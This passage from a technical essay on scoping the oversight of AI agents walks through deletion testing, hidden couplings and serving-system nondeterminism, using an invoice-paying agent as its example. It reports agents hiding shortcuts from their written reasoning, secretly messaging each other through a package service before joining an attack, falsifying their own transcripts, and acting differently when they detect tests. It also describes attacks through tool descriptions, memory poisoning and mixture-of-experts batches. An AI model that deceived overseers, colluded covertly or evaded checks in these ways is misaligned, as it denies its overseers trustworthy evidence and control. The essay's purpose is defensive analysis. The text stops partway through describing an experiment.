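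Varying the test conditions helps to some extent. *Assessing the Impact of Execution Environment on Observation-Based Slicing* (2022) describes a version of ORBS that keeps a deletion only if the output stays the same in several environments. An overseer could likewise change the date, the amount and the vendor between runs, but can only vary conditions that somebody has thought of. *ORBS and the limits of static slicing* (Binkley, Gold and colleagues, 2015) describes the results of such tests as an under-approximation, meaning that they may leave out real dependencies. A cone of influence may instead include dependencies that aren't real, so it can support a sound narrowing.

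### The number of tests

Testing every combination of deletions would catch all the hidden copies, but there are too many combinations to test. A context with 200 pieces has 2^200 of them, and each rerun would take 11.5 seconds if it ran at the speed of the undefended agent in the AttriGuard tests.

| Pieces deleted together | Number of tests | Time, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| One | 200 | 38 minutes |
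| Two | 19,900 | 2.6 days |
| Three | 1,313,400 | 175 days |
| Every possible set | 2²⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | about 6 × 10⁵³ years |

Running the tests in parallel would make it practical to delete pieces in pairs, and perhaps in triples. As a shortcut, the overseer can also delete everything proposed for exclusion at once. If the action stays the same, the remaining pieces were enough to produce it in that run, however many copies of the same information the deleted part contained.

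Even 2²⁰⁰ tests would not prove independence, because each test either keeps a piece as it is or removes it. No test replaces a piece with different content, so if the notes file is empty during the tests, none of them will include the fraudster's note.

### What 300 unchanged reruns can support

Instead of trying to prove that the notes never matter, an overseer could estimate how often they do. Suppose the notes change the payment for a fraction p of invoices. The probability that n independent tests all show no change is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

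p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If 300 tests show no changes, the limit is 0.99%, so the overseer can say with 95% confidence that the notes change fewer than 1% of payments.

That limit is useful, but a company that pays 10,000 invoices a year could still have almost 100 payments that depend on the notes. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests. Checking many pieces also requires more tests for each one, because a 5% chance of error per piece adds up. To be 95% confident about all 200 pieces at once at the original limit, the overseer needs about 830 tests per piece, all showing no change, or 166,000 in total.

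The limit applies only to cases like the ones tested. If the overseer reruns a single invoice 300 times, the limit covers that invoice and the randomness in the model's output. If the overseer instead reruns 300 invoices drawn at random from last month, the limit covers last month's invoices and whatever notes the agent had then. Neither test gives a limit for notes that someone writes to change a payment.

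Experiments by He and colleagues show how large the difference can be. With Gemini, a defense called MELON stopped every standard attack on the 61 tasks that they later gave to the automated attacker. By the formula, the success rate of such attacks is below about 5%, if we treat the tasks as independent. When the automated attacker could adapt to the defense, it succeeded on 50 of the 61.

### Asking the model what it relied on

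Asking the model which documents it used, or reading the reasoning it wrote before acting, takes much less work than deleting documents and rerunning the model. However, experiments suggest that these accounts are often incomplete.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports a test in which researchers added a hint about the answer to a question and examined the cases where the model used it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, a reader of the reasoning would not have known that the hint had any effect. Both models are well over a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

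Training can make the omissions more frequent. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that penalized the model for taking shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended. The penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well, and the share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

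Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%, while words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

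If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The model would have mentioned 80 of them, down from 89, and left out 46, up from 11. An overseer who relied on the model's reasoning would have seen slightly fewer shortcuts even though the total had risen.

These figures don't measure how often an ordinary agent leaves a document out of its explanation, because taking a shortcut is different from relying on a note. But even before the penalty had its effect, the model failed to mention about one shortcut in nine. He et al. add that an agent influenced by planted text may invent a harmless justification for its actions. The overseer should read the notes file if the invoice agent mentions it, and should not skip the file just because the agent doesn't.

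### Choosing what to read first

Deletion tests are more reliable when they find a change than when they don't. If the agent pays Alder without the notes and Birch with them, and repeated runs rule out random variation, then the payment depends on the notes, because the definition of dependency requires only one such pair of states. Overseers can therefore confidently add an item to the scope based on a deletion test, but they can't use one to remove an item.

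Ranking passages by influence can also save a lot of reading. Štorek and colleagues used GIF to select passages for a small language model that looked for attacks and leaks. On AgentDojo, this took 27% to 37% of the tokens needed for a model to read the whole run. Across their tests, the small model was at least as accurate as a much larger one, GPT-5.5, at less than one eightieth of the cost. These results are for known kinds of attack, so they support reading the highest-ranked passages first, but not skipping the rest when the property has to hold every time.

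Ranking is most useful after something has gone wrong. Suppose the agent has paid Birch for Alder's invoice and the context has 200 pieces. The overseer can delete half of them, keeping the invoice and the vendor table, and rerun the agent to see whether it chooses Alder. If it does, the cause is in the deleted half, and the overseer divides that half again. When a single piece is responsible, this finds it in about eight rounds. If deleting either half leaves the payment unchanged, each half may contain a copy of the false statement, and the overseer has to search both.

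## Hidden couplings through tools, memory, files and people

An overseer can run a deletion test only on items that somebody has listed. If the list leaves out the item that changed the payment, every test can show no effect.

A hidden coupling is a real dependency missing from the graph used to choose the scope, whereas a known dependency stays in the graph even if somebody has judged it to be small. For example, if the overseer of version 2 reruns 300 invoices without the calendar and the payments stay the same, the arrow from the calendar to the payment remains, with an estimate that it affects fewer than 1% of payments. Anyone who doubts the estimate can run more tests. A hidden coupling has no arrow or estimate, so nobody thinks to test it, and its effect may be large. A dependency hidden from the overseer can still be familiar to the developer who connected the two systems.

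Butler Lampson first stated the problem clearly in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), long before AI agents existed. He asked how to run a program so that it cannot leak its user's data. He pointed out that blocking its files and messages is not enough, because programs can also communicate through channels not designed for communication. For example, one program can slow the computer down and another can notice the delay. Lampson was mainly concerned with programs that leak data on purpose, whereas many of the couplings around an agent arise by accident. Some run through the hardware or the model's training, but an overseer can find others in the agent's ordinary software and in the people who use it.

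### Tools that the agent never calls

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A program called an MCP server sends the harness a name and a description for each tool it offers. The protocol doesn't specify how much of this the model must see, but according to *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026), existing implementations put the full descriptions in the context. The context therefore includes descriptions of tools the model never uses.

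This defeats the rule "inspect only the tools that were used". Security researchers at Invariant Labs (*MCP Security Notification*) and Trail of Bits (*Jumping the line*) warned about the problem in April 2025. Later that year, Wang, Gao and colleagues (*MCPTox*) tested agents with tool descriptions that contained harmful instructions. The agents never ran the tools with these descriptions, but they used legitimate tools to follow the instructions in an average of 36.5% of valid responses across 20 model settings.

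An unused tool can have a large effect even without an attacker. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 simple questions, first with no tools and then with access to one tool that was related to the subject but couldn't answer the question. The share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%.

| Model | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool available | Trials in which the model called the tool |
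|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% |

Flash-Lite lost 380 previously correct answers but called the tool in only 39 trials, so at least 341 of those answers went wrong without a tool call for an overseer to find in the log. In one case, the model could identify an anemometer until it was given a weather tool. Then it replied that it could only provide weather information. Adding a short instruction that tools are optional and don't limit what the model may answer recovered most of the lost answers, so the models had apparently treated the tool as a restriction. These models are no longer current, and two of the six were almost unaffected, so an overseer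 would have to test the particular model in use.

Tools can also affect each other through the harness. Microsoft's *How to diagnose conflicts between AI agent extensions* (2026) explains that when a developer installs many extensions, the harness may shorten or drop some tool descriptions to save space. Installing one tool can then change what the model reads about another, and so how often the model uses it. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) found that editing a tool's description alone made some models use the tool up to ten times as often.

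This breaks premise 2 because the overseer's list of inputs to the model's rule is incomplete. For example, version 3 of the invoice agent might have a tool for looking up which companies share an owner, with a description saying that vendors often bill through a sister company. Even if the agent never calls this tool, the description could make the model more likely to choose Birch for Alder's invoice, though the weak property would still hold.

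To check the strong property, the overseer has to keep the description of every tool the agent was offered, as the model received it. A copy saved at installation may be out of date, because MCP servers can change the tools they list at any time. Only 226 of the 1,470 servers surveyed in Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* declared that they could do so.

### Memory from earlier sessions

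*MemHarmBench* (2026) gives an example, similar to the invoice agent, in which a note from one session can affect a later one. An agent imports a note with an instruction to use a company called Harbor Clearing in future expense summaries. In a later session, the user asks for a routine summary, and the agent names Harbor Clearing as the recipient instead of Northstar Travel. The task appears to have succeeded because the agent produced the requested summary.

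*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) showed that ordinary, well-meant instructions can have a similar effect. The researchers gave agents small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent wrote a note for future sessions. The researchers then loaded the note into new sessions with simulated high-stakes tasks. They counted an irreversible action as unsafe if the agent took it without first asking the user or running a check that would have revealed a problem.

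Without memory, the agents took unsafe actions in fewer than 1% of runs. With the notes, the rate was 66% to 81% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 35% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.7, depending on the type of task. In one example, an agent that had learned not to ask for confirmation during a clean-up later sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. Liang and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out harmful effects, so the rates don't predict how often agents take unsafe actions in normal use.

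An overseer who reads the note in the later session may still be misled by it. One note recorded that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". This looks like a valid instruction, and the overseer would have to read the earlier session to learn that the user was talking about minor deletions. Of 599 such notes, 93% were broader than what the user had said. When the researchers loaded the full transcript of the earlier session instead of a note, the two models still took unsafe actions in 10% to 60% of runs.

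Sometimes the user never saw the earlier activity. Some assistants run at intervals in the background and read material. If the user later asks one to save its session, it may save that material too. In tests reported in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026), false content saved to memory this way changed the agent's behavior in a new session in 17.8% to 75.6% of cases, depending on how the user had asked it to save.

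Memory breaks premise 3 when the overseer's model covers only one session, because an earlier session outside the model writes to one of the model's variables. An overseer who follows the rule "inspect only this session" then misses that cause.

To detect the effect, the overseer can run the same request with and without the memory. Watching whether errors become more common over time isn't enough. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) showed this with 1,867 emails from the energy company Enron. Privacy leaks and other violations accumulated as an agent worked through the mailbox, but they also accumulated for an agent without memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse. The researchers therefore saved copies of the memory at different stages and ran the same requests with each copy. They attributed a violation to memory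 only if the response without memory was safe and they could trace the unsafe content to something in the memory. The rate of these violations tended to rise as the memory grew.

### Files that several agents share

Agents can influence each other whenever one can read what another has written. The shared item may be a code repository, a list of support tickets or an ordinary file, and the agents don't need to be working on the same task.

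The clearest case happened at OpenAI in 2026, when the company was running cybersecurity evaluations with agents it meant to keep isolated from one another. The agents all installed software through the same internal package service, and they began using it to leave each other messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days in July. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Like Lampson's slow computer, the package service was not designed for communication, but METR notes that it doesn't keep its users' activity separate.

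Reading one agent's log wouldn't have explained its behavior, because some of its goals had come from other agents. Clearing the channel once wasn't enough either. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company rebuilt the package service in early July, which deleted the messages, but the agents had a new message board by July 8.

Shared files can also cause errors when no agent is trying to communicate. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) explains that agents working in parallel often write to the same files without locks, which would make one agent wait for another to finish. Suppose Alder really does change banks, and two agents maintain the vendor table:

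1. Both agents open the table, which lists Alder's account as 1111.
2. The first agent changes the account to 3333 and saves the table.
3. The second agent adds a new vendor to its own copy and saves that, which restores 1111.

Both agents did their jobs correctly, but the invoice agent will now pay Alder's old account. An overseer who inspects one agent at a time will find nothing wrong.

Only some systems keep parallel runs separate, so an overseer has to check whether runs share anything. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes checks on 14 setups for running agents. In one scoring system, different attempts could overwrite each other's results because they shared a workspace. In a simulated shop, each trial loaded a fresh copy of the data, and a test confirmed that two copies were independent.

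A shared file breaks premise 3, because agents outside the overseer's model can write to it. It also breaks premise 5 if the overseer believed that the runs were isolated. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, recommends treating any storage that different runs can write to as a messaging system. Agents can still communicate after the official channels are removed. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers gave agents misaligned goals and turned off their memory tool, and some of the agents passed the goals on through shared files instead.

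### How the notes file affects version 1

The cone of influence for version 1 of the invoice agent left out the notes file, because no rule that led to the payment read it. That was correct when nothing changed the vendor table. But suppose the company adds a second agent, which reads the notes every night and updates the vendor table with any new bank details. Suppose also that the invoice agent saves colleagues' chat messages about vendors in its notes. The code that makes the payments is the same as before, but the backward search now goes further:

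| Variable | What its rule reads without the second agent | What its rule reads with the second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Account paid | vendor table, vendor id | vendor table, vendor id |
| Vendor id | invoice text | invoice text |
| Vendor table | nothing, because it doesn't change | its earlier contents, notes file |
| Notes file | not in the cone | its earlier contents, chat message |

The cone has grown from four variables to six, and only the calendar is still outside it.

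On Monday, a false chat message says that Alder's account is now 9999. The invoice agent saves the message in its notes and pays Alder's invoice to account 1111, the one listed in the table. That night, the second agent reads the notes and changes the table. On Tuesday, another invoice arrives from Alder, and version 1 pays account 9999.

Both properties still hold. Account 9999 is in the table, so the weak property holds, and the table lists it for Alder, so the strong property does too. The earlier proof was correct, but it was useful only because the overseer assumed that every listed account was genuine. The company wants to pay only an account that it has confirmed with the vendor named in the invoice. When only trusted staff could edit the table, and they confirmed every account, the strong property guaranteed this. Now the notes file and the chat message can lead to payment of an unconfirmed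 account even when the strong property holds.

The problem isn't obvious from the logs. On Tuesday, the invoice agent looked up the right vendor and paid the listed account. The second agent had updated the table from the notes, as intended. The best place to start is the table's change history, which would show that the second agent edited Alder's entry on Monday night. The overseer can then trace the new number back to the notes and the chat message. Alternatively, the company could require someone to confirm new bank details with the vendor, using contact details from a separate source, before the bank details go into the table. As long as that person doesn't rely on the notes, the overseer can go back to leaving the notes out of the inspection.

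### People who act on the agent's advice

If a clerk rather than the second agent updated the vendor table each night, the payment would depend on the notes in the same way. But no software would record what the clerk had read, and the change history would show only that an authorized employee had edited the table.

People can also change what an agent is allowed to do. Suppose the invoice agent reports every day that it could not pay several invoices because the table was out of date, and after a week the clerk gives it permission to edit the table. The agent's reports have now affected its own permissions, and any check that assumed the agent could not edit the table is no longer valid.

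*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping one graph of who gave authority to whom and another of where information came from. The distinction is useful, but the clerk connects the two graphs, because information from the agent led to a grant of authority. An overseer who looks only at the authority graph will see a valid permission from someone entitled to give it, but not the agent's influence on it.

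The Memory Trap experiment contains a small loop of this kind. The agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, and the agent recorded the answer. Across five models, 69% to 94% of the notes stated a standing rule for future sessions, so the agent's question changed how it would treat later tasks. The user was a script, so the experiment doesn't show how often real people react this way. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes a similar loop with personal information, in which an agent mentions something it believes about the user, the user replies as if it were true, and the reply strengthens the stored belief.

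The rule "take permissions and human decisions as given" fails under this coupling because a person outside the overseer's model writes to its variables, which breaks premise 3. Adding the person to the model fixes premise 3 but breaks premise 1, since nobody can write down the clerk's update rule. As with approvals, everything the clerk saw belongs in the scope, including the agent's own messages. The clerk could record the reason for each change and the documents behind it, although people don't always know what persuaded them.

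### Agents that react to the inspection

An inspection can also change the behavior it is supposed to measure. During a test, a model's context often contains signs that it is a test, such as invented company names or an unusually tidy set of files. If the model behaves more carefully when it notices these signs, the results won't show how it behaves in normal use. Repeating the same kind of test won't reveal the less careful behavior, just as it wouldn't reveal the effect of the planted note that applied only in December.

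The events at OpenAI show that an agent's beliefs about an inspection can strongly affect its behavior. Many of the agents had already found the answers to their tasks by cheating, but wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found them. Some continued the attack for days to get around this imaginary check, which had no effect on their scores. METR found that agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some falsified material, all of it small in scale. An overseer who relied on those transcripts would have been using evidence that the agents had written partly for the scorer.

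The opposite mistake is also possible. Raftari describes incidents in which Anthropic's models attacked real computer systems during security tests. The models' instructions described an offline simulation, but a configuration error had left the test environment connected to the internet. In one case, a model saw evidence that its target was real but treated that evidence as part of the exercise. In another, a different model recognized that the target was real and stopped. The models' behavior seems to have depended partly on whether they thought they were in a test, though the comparison is between different models in different situations.

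We can't tell from these incidents how often models recognize tests. Anthropic initially found three incidents in a review of 141,006 evaluation sessions, but in many of those sessions the model may never have had access to a real target. The review also left out some sessions, and a fourth incident came to light only after Anthropic examined them.

The rule "inspect the agent in tests and trust it in use" therefore fails, because premise 5 requires the agent in use to behave like the one the overseer examined. The overseer can compare the agent's behavior in matched cases with and without obvious signs of a test, and compare both with a random sample of real runs. As with deletion tests, finding no difference wouldn't rule out the coupling, since the model may have recognized all the test cases as tests. Proofs that hold for any model output avoid this problem. For example, the weak property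 holds in version 3 whether or not the model treats the run as a test, provided the lookup code is the same in tests and in use.

### Observations that reveal a coupling

| Coupling | Broken premise | Observation that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The description of an unused tool | 2: the list of inputs is incomplete | Removing a tool that the agent didn't call changes what the agent does |
| Memory from an earlier session | 3: something outside the model writes to its variables | The same request leads to different actions with and without the memory |
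| A file that several agents share | 3, and also 5 if the runs were supposed to be isolated | The file contains a change that the inspected agent didn't make, or one run can read a harmless marker written in another |
| A person who acts on the agent's advice | 3, or 1 if the overseer adds the person to the model | A permission or record changes after a message from the agent, and the person gives that message as the reason |
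| An agent that recognizes a test | 5: the real system differs from the one examined | The agent acts differently in matched cases with and without signs of a test |

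## Hidden couplings through serving systems, hardware and training

Couplings through tools, memory and files leave traces where an overseer can look, such as a change history or a list of permissions. Other couplings come from the computers that run the agent's model or from the model's training. A graph built from the agent's code and logs doesn't contain these. Most of them break premise 5, because the real system does something that the overseer's description leaves out.

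### Other customers' requests

Many companies use a language model that runs on a provider's servers. To save money, the provider groups requests that arrive at about the same time and processes them as a batch. Mathematically, each request's calculation usually involves only its own text, but the batch can affect the answer through rounding.

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. The order depends on the batch size. A small batch would leave much of the processor idle, so the software may split a long sum into parts, add up the parts in parallel and then combine the results. With a large batch, it can calculate each sum in one piece.

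The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model ranks first. This happens even at temperature zero, where the model always chooses the top-ranked token. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported an experiment in which a large Qwen model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. The most common answer appeared 78 times. All the answers had the same first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

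On an ordinary server, the model's output also depends on the batch, which the customer can't see. An overseer might therefore be wrong to treat the output as a fixed function of the context and the random draw.

Batching rarely changes which token a model chooses. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes a test of a small model on 32,640 token choices, first with one input at a time and then in batches of 32. Batching changed 62 of the choices (0.19%), all at points where the two leading tokens had nearly equal scores. Two unbatched runs produced identical choices, so batching caused the changes.

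One changed token can alter the rest of an answer. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers a model gave when it ran each request alone with those it gave on a busy server. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and almost none matched after it.

The new wording often leads to the same conclusion. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, gave two models 1,319 school math problems at three levels of server load:

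| Model | Problems where the text changed | Problems where the final answer changed | Accuracy across the three loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 790 | 33 (2.5%) | 93.7% to 94.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 484 | 16 (1.2%) | 94.6% to 94.9% |

The load had little effect on how many answers were right, but some effect on which ones. An overseer estimating an error rate from many invoices can therefore usually ignore the batch, though measuring small differences between agents still requires repeated runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that one coding agent's score ranged from 18.2% to 21.4% over repeated runs at temperature zero. Scores can also vary for reasons other than the batch, such as tools responding differently from run to run.

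The batch matters more when the overseer wants to explain a single payment. Suppose the model in version 3 of the invoice agent assigns almost equal probabilities to Alder and Birch. It might choose Birch on a busy afternoon and Alder when the overseer reruns the invoice at night without the notes file. The overseer would then wrongly conclude that the notes file caused the choice of Birch. To avoid this mistake, the overseer should first rerun the invoice several times at different times of day with nothing removed.

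Batching could also make a model accept a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) warns against treating every changed output as a safety problem and recommends comparing the effect of batching on safety questions with its effect on ordinary ones.

### Results saved from earlier requests

Servers also save intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. This technique, called prefix caching, is especially useful for agents, which resend their whole growing conversation to the model at every step. But reusing saved results can change the order of additions, as batching does.

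*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) separates the effect of prefix caching from that of batching by sending one request at a time. The experiment used 80 multi-step tasks and ten combinations of model, number format and serving software. With prefix caching off, every repeated run was identical, across 277,280 tokens in total. Turning caching on changed the course of 36.2% to 91.2% of the tasks, depending on the combination.

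These rates are much higher than 0.19% because each task took about ten requests, and a single different tool call changes what the agent reads next. The models were also small, and most used reduced-precision weights. On one engine, one model's rate rose from 37.4% with 16-bit weights to 82.5% with 4-bit weights.

Restoring the cache to the same state before each run made the results repeatable. The cache is therefore another input to the model's rule, as in premise 2, but it isn't in the request or the agent's log. As with batching, the effect of caching on average accuracy was too small to detect. In a separate test on 500 math problems, caching turned nine wrong answers into right ones and three right answers into wrong ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

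### Making the output independent of the batch

Xin and colleagues give an exact definition of what a server needs to guarantee. If F(x, B) is the output for request x in batch B, with the model, settings and random seed fixed, the server is batch-invariant when

F(x, B) = F(x, B′) for all x, B and B′.

This has the same form as noninterference, with the other requests as the inputs that must not affect the output. In their definition, B also includes the saved results.

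Thinking Machines Lab achieved this by rewriting the server's kernels, the small programs that perform each operation, so that they always add numbers in the same order. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical, but the new kernels were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. On one popular serving system, Gond and colleagues found that a single request needing repeatable output slowed its whole batch of 11 requests from 931 tokens per second to 415.

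Later methods reduce this overhead. In Gond and colleagues' method, the server generates text quickly, then rechecks it in batches of a fixed shape and redoes anything that doesn't match. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches so they always have a repeatable shape.

Many fast kernels already add numbers in an order that doesn't depend on the batch, but the server still uses the batch to decide which kernel to run. Detent, a tool by Xin and colleagues, turns the code that makes this decision into a dependency graph and looks for the fewest values to hold constant so that no path leads from the batch to the decision. For one attention kernel, the graph had 8,076 values, and fixing three of them was enough. In the main tests, servers using Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard servers, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the servers' own repeatable modes.

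With a batch-invariant server, an overseer can replay a recorded request and check the output exactly. This works only with the same model on the same setup, so upgrading the server may change the answers. Repeatable answers can also be wrong. If the fixed order of additions causes the model to choose Birch wrongly, the agent will pay Birch every time.

### Shared capacity in mixture-of-experts models

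In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several alternative components called experts, and the model sends each token to only a few of them. Some versions limit how many tokens from a batch each expert may process. Suppose a batch contains two requests of two tokens each, all four tokens are assigned to the same expert, and that expert can process only two. The first request's tokens fill the expert, so the second request's tokens skip it.

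Here the other request changes the calculation itself, not just the rounding. Batch-invariant kernels don't prevent this, because they work only if each output depends mathematically on its own request alone.

Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, demonstrated an attack on Mixtral, an open model. The attack needs a limit on how many of a batch's tokens each expert can take, which Mixtral doesn't normally have, so they added one. They controlled seven of the eight requests in a batch and changed them at random, keeping the changes that helped, until the model's most likely answer to the eighth request, "1+1=", changed from 2 to 1. The attack worked when each expert could take up to 40% of the batch's tokens, and failed when it could take half or more.

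The same coupling can leak information. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, recovered 4,833 of the 4,838 characters in another user's messages. However, they tested only the first two layers of Mixtral and changed how it assigns tokens to experts. They also assumed that the attacker has a copy of the model and can repeatedly put requests into the victim's batch.

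Neither experiment involved a commercial service, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown. An overseer can rule out the effect if the provider confirms that the experts have no capacity limit, or one large enough for the whole batch. The overseer needs to check again after upgrades, because a provider might add limits to make the model faster. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025), for example, proposes dropping excess tokens to speed up inference.

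For the strong property, the overseer should treat shared capacity as a possible cause of a wrong vendor id. The weak property still holds in version 3, whatever other customers send.

### What response times reveal

Prefix caching can also leak information without changing any output. A server responds faster when it has already processed the beginning of a prompt. If customers share a cache, one can send a guess and judge from the response time whether another recently sent a prompt that begins the same way. In principle, an attacker could recover a whole prompt by extending the guess piece by piece.

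*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 17 providers in September and October 2024. The tests detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all their customers. At least five providers made changes after Gu and colleagues reported the problem.

Even when a provider keeps its customers' caches separate, customers who reach it through another company can end up sharing one. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no sharing between customers who used them directly. It did find sharing at all three when requests went through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. OpenRouter used its own account for all its customers, so the providers treated them as one. Sharing occurred in every Groq test that reported cache use, but in only 4.8% of the OpenAI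 tests. It stopped when customers supplied their own account keys through OpenRouter.

The coupling through a shared cache doesn't affect which account the invoice agent pays, so an overseer of payments can ignore it. It does matter if the overseer must ensure that nobody outside the company can learn which vendors it uses. Giving each customer a separate cache fixes the problem, and the overseer has to check that every company handling the request does this.

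### A correct proof about the wrong machine

Timing causes similar problems for some of the strongest proofs in computer security. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, the part of an operating system that controls what each program can access. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013) gave a computer-checked proof that the kernel, when configured correctly, enforces a form of noninterference between programs. The proof covers the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code. It assumes that the hardware and compiler work correctly, and explicitly excludes timing channels, such as the slowed computer in Lampson's example.

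Five years later, Kocher and colleagues showed in *Spectre Attacks* (2018) how serious such an exclusion can be. Modern processors save time by guessing what a program will do next. In one version of the attack, a program checks that a requested position is inside a list before reading it:

1. The attacker first makes many valid requests, so that the processor learns to expect the check to succeed.
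2. The attacker then requests a position outside the list, where the computer stores a secret. While the check is still in progress, the processor guesses that it will succeed and reads the secret.
3. The program's next instruction uses the value it has just read to choose another memory location, and the processor copies that location into its cache.
4. The check fails, and the processor discards the results. But the copy stays in the cache, and the attacker can work out the secret by measuring which location is now faster to read.

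A program slicer would conclude that the program never uses the secret, which is correct under the rules of its programming language. The processor's final results follow those rules, but its timing does not. In one of Kocher and colleagues' tests, the attack read about 10 kilobytes per second, which is enough to copy a vendor table quickly.

Spectre doesn't change which account the agent pays, because the processor throws away the results of its wrong guesses. An overseer can therefore ignore Spectre when checking the two payment properties, but not when checking secrecy. Software and processor updates block many versions of the attack. Keeping untrusted programs off any machine that handles the secrets is a more thorough remedy.

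Faults in the systems that run the model can also affect an agent's answers directly. InfoQ (2025) summarizes Anthropic's report on three overlapping faults in August and September 2025. One sent requests to the wrong type of server and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. Another, in a compiler, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. A customer's agent could have behaved differently during that time even though its code, prompts and chosen model had not changed. Proofs that hold for any model output still apply after such a fault, but test results from the previous month may not. An overseer can look for these faults by sending the agent the same test invoices every day and watching for a drop in accuracy.

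### The lock on Mars Pathfinder

In 1997, NASA's Mars Pathfinder lander began restarting itself a few days after it started collecting weather data. Glenn Reeves, who led the team that wrote its software, later described the cause. Three tasks shared one processor, which always ran the most urgent task that was ready:

| Task | Priority | Used the lock? |
|---|---|---|
| Moving data around the spacecraft | high | yes |
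| Communications | medium | no |
| Collecting weather data | low | yes |

Occasionally, the weather task was holding the lock when the high-priority task needed it, so the high-priority task had to wait. That wait should have been short, but if the communications task became ready at that moment, it interrupted the weather task, which then couldn't finish and release the lock. The high-priority task missed its deadline, and another part of the software responded by restarting the computer.

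The communications task never used the lock, and its data did not affect the data the high-priority task was moving. A graph of data dependencies would therefore have no arrow between the two tasks, even though the communications task could delay the high-priority one. The engineers had seen the restarts before landing but could not reproduce them, because they occurred only under a rare combination of timings.

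The lander kept the data it had already collected, but each restart postponed the rest of that day's work. The engineers fixed the problem by turning on priority inheritance, which temporarily gives a task holding a lock the priority of the most urgent task waiting for that lock.

The same thing could happen if the invoice agent has to wait for a lock on the vendor table while a slow monthly report uses it. The delay can't make the agent pay the wrong account, so both payment properties still hold, but "the agent pays every invoice by its due date" could fail. To check a property with a deadline, the overseer has to include everything that shares a lock, a processor or a usage limit with the agent. Developers can instead give the agent its own read-only copy of the table, but someone then has to keep the copy up to date.

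### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The cone of influence for version 2 includes the model's weights, which depend on the training data. An overseer might read this data for anything about vendors or payments, but *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that this kind of check can fail.

Their experiment had four steps:

1. Instruct a model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, such as owls.
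2. Have the teacher continue lists of random numbers, and discard any output that contains anything else.
3. Train a second model, the student, on thousands of these lists.
4. Ask the student for its favorite animal.

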